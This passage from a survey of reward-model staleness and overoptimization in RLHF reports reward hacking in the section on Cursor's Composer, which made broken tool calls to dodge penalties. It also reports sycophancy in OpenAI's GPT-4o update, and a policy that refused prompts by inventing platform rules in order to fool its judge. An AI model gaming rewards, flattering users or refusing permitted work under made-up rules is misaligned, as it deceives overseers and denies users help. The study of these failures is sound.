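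How much fresh feedback helps is much less certain for reinforcement learning. If divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, reaching 7.6 nats takes only 20% more steps than reaching 5.3. By the refresh formula, if each round needed a tenth of the labels, the team could run ten rounds with the labels it has and take ten times as many steps. The lower estimate assumes that the team chose all the labels in advance, and the higher one assumes that returns never diminish. Gains levelled off after three rounds in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, which suggests that the true figure is well below ten.

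The online methods also use more computation to learn more from each label. They generate 32 responses per label, including those used only to update the policy, compared with four in offline training. If generation becomes cheaper, a team can spend the savings on more of this search and get a better reward model from the same number of labels, in addition to whatever extra optimization pressure it applies.

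### Refreshing in production

Anthropic was already updating its reward model about once a week in 2022. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar process at Meta, which collected more than a million comparisons from labellers in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions of its chat model. Before training each new version, Meta collected labels on responses from the latest one to keep the reward model up to date. It also included responses from the version before that. Li and Yan later recommended this practice too, but Meta used it to compare the versions at no extra cost and to get more varied responses.

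The third version got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Until then, Meta had trained each version only on the best responses from the version before. It then added the best responses from all earlier versions, which it says fixed the problem.

Labelling probably limited the speed of this process more than computation did. PPO training took 200 to 400 iterations. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so training it took about 18 to 37 hours, while new labels came only once a week.

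Meta has since published measurements of how quickly a reward model becomes stale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained a new reward model whenever a batch of human preference labels arrived and tested it on the other batches. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with labellers who had chatted with the characters live. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

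| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| 18 October 2024 | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 18 November 2024 | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December 2024 | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The September reward model was no better than guessing on the next batch, less than four weeks later. Its accuracy fell less on comparisons of stored conversations, from 72.5% to 57.2%. New labels restored accuracy on the new batch but barely changed it on old ones, so little of what a reward model could learn from labellers' preferences in one batch applied to another. The table can't show how much of the decline came from optimization, because the conversations and the product were changing as well as the policy.

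Regular refreshes did not prevent overoptimization within a round. Judged by the reward model's scores, version 12 had a 70.7% win rate against the previous version on prompts from users, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But its win rate was only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers, and usage fell by 2.9% when real users tried it. Emoji use had also risen sharply. Meta now tries to keep the win rate on the reward model below 65%, and ideally at 60%, in every round. For comparison, when a reward model picks the better of two responses, that response outscores a single fresh one up to 67% of the time. The next three versions stayed under the limit and raised engagement again.

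Fresh prompts helped even without new labels. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning twice, once on prompts from conversations with the latest version and once on prompts from earlier versions. The recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement among active users. A better reward model could not fix other faults. When the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, the policy's average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps, because it was copying emojis from earlier in the conversations.

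Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, refreshes its feedback far more often. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training the company's coding model, Composer, directly on users' responses. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, converts reactions into rewards, updates the model and checks it for regressions. It can release a new version every five hours, or more than 30 times in the week that Meta waited for one batch of labels. In a trial with users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

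Composer still found ways to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it asked the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and changed the reward. In each case the feedback was only hours old, but the rule that turned user behaviour into a reward had stayed the same, and a model can exploit a fixed rule much as it can a fixed reward model.

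### When fresh feedback points the wrong way

Fresh labels pass on a labeller's preference for flattery just as old ones do, and a more efficient method passes it on sooner.

User feedback contributed to sycophancy on a large scale in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers.

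A small change in the weight of a signal can reverse what a policy learns. Suppose that the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.5, while user ratings score them at 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer leads by

0.2 × (1 − w) − 0.3 × w = 0.2 − 0.5w

Each step of optimization favours honesty when w is below 0.4 and flattery when w is above 0.4. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its weights or say how much each change contributed.

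OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release, and it trusted the trial users who liked the new version over the expert testers who had doubts. It released the update on 24 and 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday the 27th, and began restoring the old version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

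More ratings would not have helped, because the same users who supplied the feedback also approved the result in the trial. The expert testers came closest to an evaluation whose errors differed from the reward's.

Meta found similar faults in user feedback and gave it a smaller role. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups learns to reward flattery. They also seldom rewarded a clarifying question, even if it led to a better answer later. Nie and colleagues concluded that such signals were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning, so they use the signals only to help choose among sampled responses. Trained labellers still supply the main reward. But Meta judges success by engagement, and people may keep talking to a chatbot for reasons that don't benefit them.

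User feedback can also influence a model without any explicit reward. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) studies training each generation of a model on outputs that users of the previous generation chose to keep. The paper argues that this selection works like reinforcement learning with an implicit reward, which may be hard for developers to control and could conflict with safety training.

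Cheaper optimization gives developers more reason to use user feedback. Unlike batches of paid labels, user reactions arrive continuously and cost almost nothing to collect, so they can keep up with faster training. Using them reduces staleness but introduces whatever biases users have when they rate answers.

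## Can AI feedback or sturdier reward models replace new human labels?

AI feedback and sturdier reward models can each replace some new human labels. AI feedback, meaning labels or scores from a model, costs far less than human labels and arrives as fast as a developer can run the model. Sturdier reward models make better use of the labels a team already has. But a policy can learn to exploit a model judge just as it exploits a reward model, and new labels from that judge then reward the exploit. Cheaper computation therefore leads to a better judge only where some model has already learned the human preferences that the current judge misses.

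### How a model supplies labels

The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write a list of principles, such as "choose the more honest response". The model first criticizes and rewrites its own responses according to these principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. Next, it writes two responses to each prompt, and an AI evaluator picks the one that fits the principles better. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, or the policy directly, just as they would use human choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers A to B with the probability that the evaluator does. It adds that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarization and dialogue.

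*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports the cost of labelling TikTok comments for hate speech, a simpler task than preference labelling. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Human labellers cost 8.3 cents per comment, 77 times as much. A preference label requires reading a prompt and two full responses. If an AI preference label therefore costs ten times as much as an AI hate-speech label, 100,000 of them cost about $1,100, compared with $67,000 for human ones at $0.67 each.

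At that price, a team can label the policy's latest responses in every round. Two of the experiments on fresh feedback did this with a model instead of human labellers, but they don't show whether people would agree with the results.

### How well model judges agree with people

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared judges on a benchmark of real human preferences. GPT-4o picked the response people preferred in 67.7% of pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 67.3%. Human labellers typically agree with each other 60 to 75% of the time (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*), so these two judges from 2024 did about as well as a second person might have. But Skywork's own reward model, with only 8 billion parameters, reached 77.3%, so the two larger models were missing preferences that a small one could learn from data. Current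 judges are probably better than those two.

Skywork combined a small number of human labels with a very large number of AI labels. In each of eight rounds, the team trained a reward model and tested it on pairs that people had labelled. For each pair the model got wrong, the team retrieved up to eight similar pairs from an unchecked pool. A group of language models then labelled those pairs, with relevant human-labelled examples in their prompts. A later stage, with no human labelling, extended the dataset to 26 million pairs.

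The researchers tested what the human labels contributed by comparing several ways of cleaning the same pool of pairs. Cleaning by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while cleaning by people raised it by 2.3. Cleaning by language models raised the score by 0.9 points more when the models were shown similar human-labelled pairs.

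Human judgement without help also made little difference. In a separate comparison, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. With model-written notes on what to look for, they raised it by 1.1. When they could also use search engines and AI assistants to check facts and run code, they raised it by 3.2. A developer can therefore also use cheap computation to improve each human label.

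### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge can also use more compute by writing out its reasoning before each score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this delays overoptimization. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model that scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of its scores, then used those judges to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

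Every policy trained against a judge that answered immediately became overoptimized. Larger judges raised the peak in gold reward and delayed the fall that followed, as in the 2022 experiments, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. With judges that reasoned at length, gold reward kept rising. The table shows agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

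| Judge | Reasoning per score | Agreement | Gold reward of the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | None | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, with a rubric for each prompt | None | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, low effort | 43 tokens | 79.9 | Overoptimized more than at medium effort |
| 8B, medium effort | 200 tokens | 86.0 | Higher than at low effort |
| 8B, high effort | 982 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |

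Agreement on a fixed test again predicted overoptimization poorly. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than the best reasoning judge did, but policies trained against the rubric judge overoptimized.

More computation per score did not prevent overoptimization by itself. The reasoning judges in the table first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When the researchers skipped this stage and trained judges to reason by reinforcement learning on the scores alone, the policies overoptimized as before. A written explanation contains far more information about the gold judge's standards than a number from 0 to 9, so the successful judges had better data as well as more computation. This makes the result hard to compare with that of Raychev and colleagues, whose reward models usually produced better policies when they didn't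 reason.

Reasoning judges are also expensive. The experiment used 32 A100 chips to train each policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, running the judge costs about $7,700, enough to buy roughly 11,500 human labels. A judge that compared responses in pairs made training take about six times as long. But faster generation lowers the cost of both the judge's reasoning and the policy's responses.

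### A policy that fooled the gold judge

The gold reward was rising, but when Liu, Yu and colleagues read their Llama policy's outputs, they found that it had stopped answering prompts. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. The output was a refusal, with the claim that the platform's rules forbade essays, followed by a marker for the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule against this request. All 100 outputs they inspected used the same strategy.

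The gold judge gave such responses high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern. The pattern also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. Both judges come from OpenAI, so they may share more weaknesses than unrelated models would.

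Fresh labels from gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge, would not have corrected this policy, because it would have labelled the refusals as good. Relabelling with a model applies the same written principles, and the same blind spots, to new responses. A person would have noticed the problem within a few responses, and checking 100 would have cost $67.

### Several reward models instead of one

An earlier approach was to train several reward models and lower the score of any response on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same labels, with different random seeds. Their scoring rules included taking the lowest of the five scores and taking the average minus a multiple of the variance.

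Suppose the five models give one response scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another response 2.5. Simple averaging picks the first response, with 3 against 2.5, because of a single high score. The worst-case rule picks the second, because its lowest score is 2.5 and the first's is 2. Subtracting half the variance from the average also picks the second, because it lowers the first response's score from 3 to 1 and leaves the second's at 2.5.

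With a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a larger gold model, both cautious rules prevented overoptimization in best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The final gold reward was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels had no errors, and about 75% higher when some were wrong. PPO still needed a KL penalty, but it could be a twentieth as strong as with a single reward model. Five reward models take about five times as much compute to train and run as one of the same size.

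Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce this kind of exploitation but do not eliminate it, because the members can share errors. For example, if every model in the ensemble scores long answers too highly, their agreement makes the inflated scores look reliable.

### Keeping only what predicts preferences

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to stop a single reward model from learning irrelevant features in the first place. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the language model's full internal representation of a response. Theirs first compresses that representation into a shorter list of numbers and adds random noise to each. Training then minimizes

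preference loss + λ × KL(compressed representation, standard normal distribution)

The second term is a penalty on information. A feature can influence the score only if it stands out from the noise, and the more it stands out, the larger the penalty. Training therefore keeps a feature only if it improves the prediction of the labels enough to outweigh the penalty. Researchers call this design an information bottleneck.

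In the compressed space, responses that exploited the reward model lay far from those of the reference policy. The researchers measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the shift in each direction in standard deviations. A shift of 0.5 is five standard deviations for a feature that usually varies by 0.1, but only a quarter of one for a feature that usually varies by 2. Their second change was to subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward during PPO.

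The experiments used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with GPT-4 as judge. On helpfulness prompts, a Llama 2 policy trained with the bottleneck won 58.5% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 13.9%. Against one trained with the worst-case ensemble, it won 44.0% and lost 17.7%. The bottleneck did not make the Llama 2 reward model more accurate on helpfulness comparisons like those in its training data, but it raised accuracy on RewardBench, which includes other kinds of comparison, from 64.9% to 68.7%.

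The bottleneck alone did less well on harmlessness. With Qwen2.5, it won 29.7% of comparisons against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty and lost 37.8%. With the distance penalty added, it won 33.9% and lost 27.1%. The bottleneck adds only small components to a language model that must process every response anyway, so scoring should take hardly any longer.

Neither change adds information about what people want. If length predicts the labels well, training will tend to preserve information about length in the bottleneck, although policies in these tests did write shorter responses. The distance penalty discourages responses unlike those the reference policy writes, including excellent ones. The penalty's most useful by-product may be a way to decide when to stop training without buying new labels, because the share of responses that were statistical outliers stayed low early on and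 rose sharply as exploitation began.

### Using the policy's internal state

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model throughout training without new labels. R2M uses the policy's hidden states, the numbers that the policy's last layer computes for each token of a response. An added attention layer extracts the relevant parts and mixes them into the reward model's own representation. Their weight in the mix starts at zero and rises to 30 to 40% during training.

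After each policy update, R2M trains the reward model on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, as if a labeller had preferred the higher-scoring one. Late in training, responses become more alike and their scores bunch together, so a second loss term spreads the scores apart. Only the attention layer and the scoring layer change. For models of the size tested, the attention layer has about 34 million weights, or 0.4% of an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The policy already computes the hidden states, so the method adds little computation.

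With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a model, from 30.2% to 38.2%. Training the reward model beforehand on labelled pairs for the same prompts raised the win rate only to 32.2%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, which seems to contradict the idea that a reward model needs new information to improve.

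The reward model's choices between high- and low-scoring responses can't explain most of this gain, because they only reflect the scores it already gives. When Huang and colleagues updated the scoring layer on these choices without the policy's hidden states, the win rate was 31.8%. When they replaced the hidden states with random noise, it was 26.4%. The extra information therefore probably came from the policy, a second pretrained model whose hidden states capture distinctions that the reward model didn't.

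The evidence is still limited. The labels in the accuracy test came from a model, so the test does not show closer agreement with people. The chat runs lasted only about 100 steps, while the trick that fooled gpt-oss-120b emerged after 700 to 1,000. If a reward model already overrates flattery, training it on its own top choices could strengthen the error. The paper's theorem gives R2M a smaller upper bound on scoring error than an ordinary reward model has, but it assumes that the added information already points towards people's true preferences.

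### Cases that the labels never covered

Suppose that in all 100,000 of a team's labels, the longer response was also the more detailed one. "People like length" and "people like detail" then explain the labels equally well. The members of an ensemble may disagree about long, empty responses, and a distance penalty may keep the policy away from them, but the team can't find out which explanation is right without information from outside the labels.

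That information can come from pretraining instead of a new label. Pretraining text contains plenty of complaints about padded writing, so a pretrained judge may already have learned that people want detail. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) shows how much of this knowledge an ordinary reward model can leave unused. Reward models usually receive only the prompt and the response. Xue put an instruction before both, explaining that the task was to judge the response's quality.

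With the same labels, this raised a Llama 3 reward model's accuracy from 64.3% to 73.0% on a cleaned version of Anthropic's comparisons, and from 67.2% to 69.2% on another dataset. Averaging over six wordings of the instruction and 12 random variations of the scoring layer raised these to 75.5% and 70.5%. The six wordings take six times as much computation, while the variations add about 7% to the scoring time. In a PPO test with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, gold reward kept rising with this reward model, but with an ordinary one it rose and then fell. The general instruction contains little information about any particular preference, so most of the gain probably comes from knowledge the model already had.

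This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that only new labels can extend a judge's reach, and it is consistent with the ceiling of Aouad and colleagues. In their model, labels are the only source of information about which responses are good. Suppose instead that a pretrained judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with gold reward, and that both are normally distributed. Moving the policy K nats towards high-scoring responses then raises gold reward by

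0.5 × σ√(2K)

At 21 nats, the gain is about 3.2 standard deviations, close to the ceiling of 3.26 in the earlier example with 100,000 labels. A mediocre judge that needed none of the team's labels could therefore produce about as much gain as all 100,000, if the correlation held however far the policy moved.

The refusals show how badly that condition can fail. Pretraining also can't settle questions that people disagree on or haven't written about, such as how blunt one company's assistant should be with an upset customer. If a team relies on AI feedback, human labels are probably most useful on the current policy's highest-scoring responses, where the AI judge's errors are likely to be concentrated.
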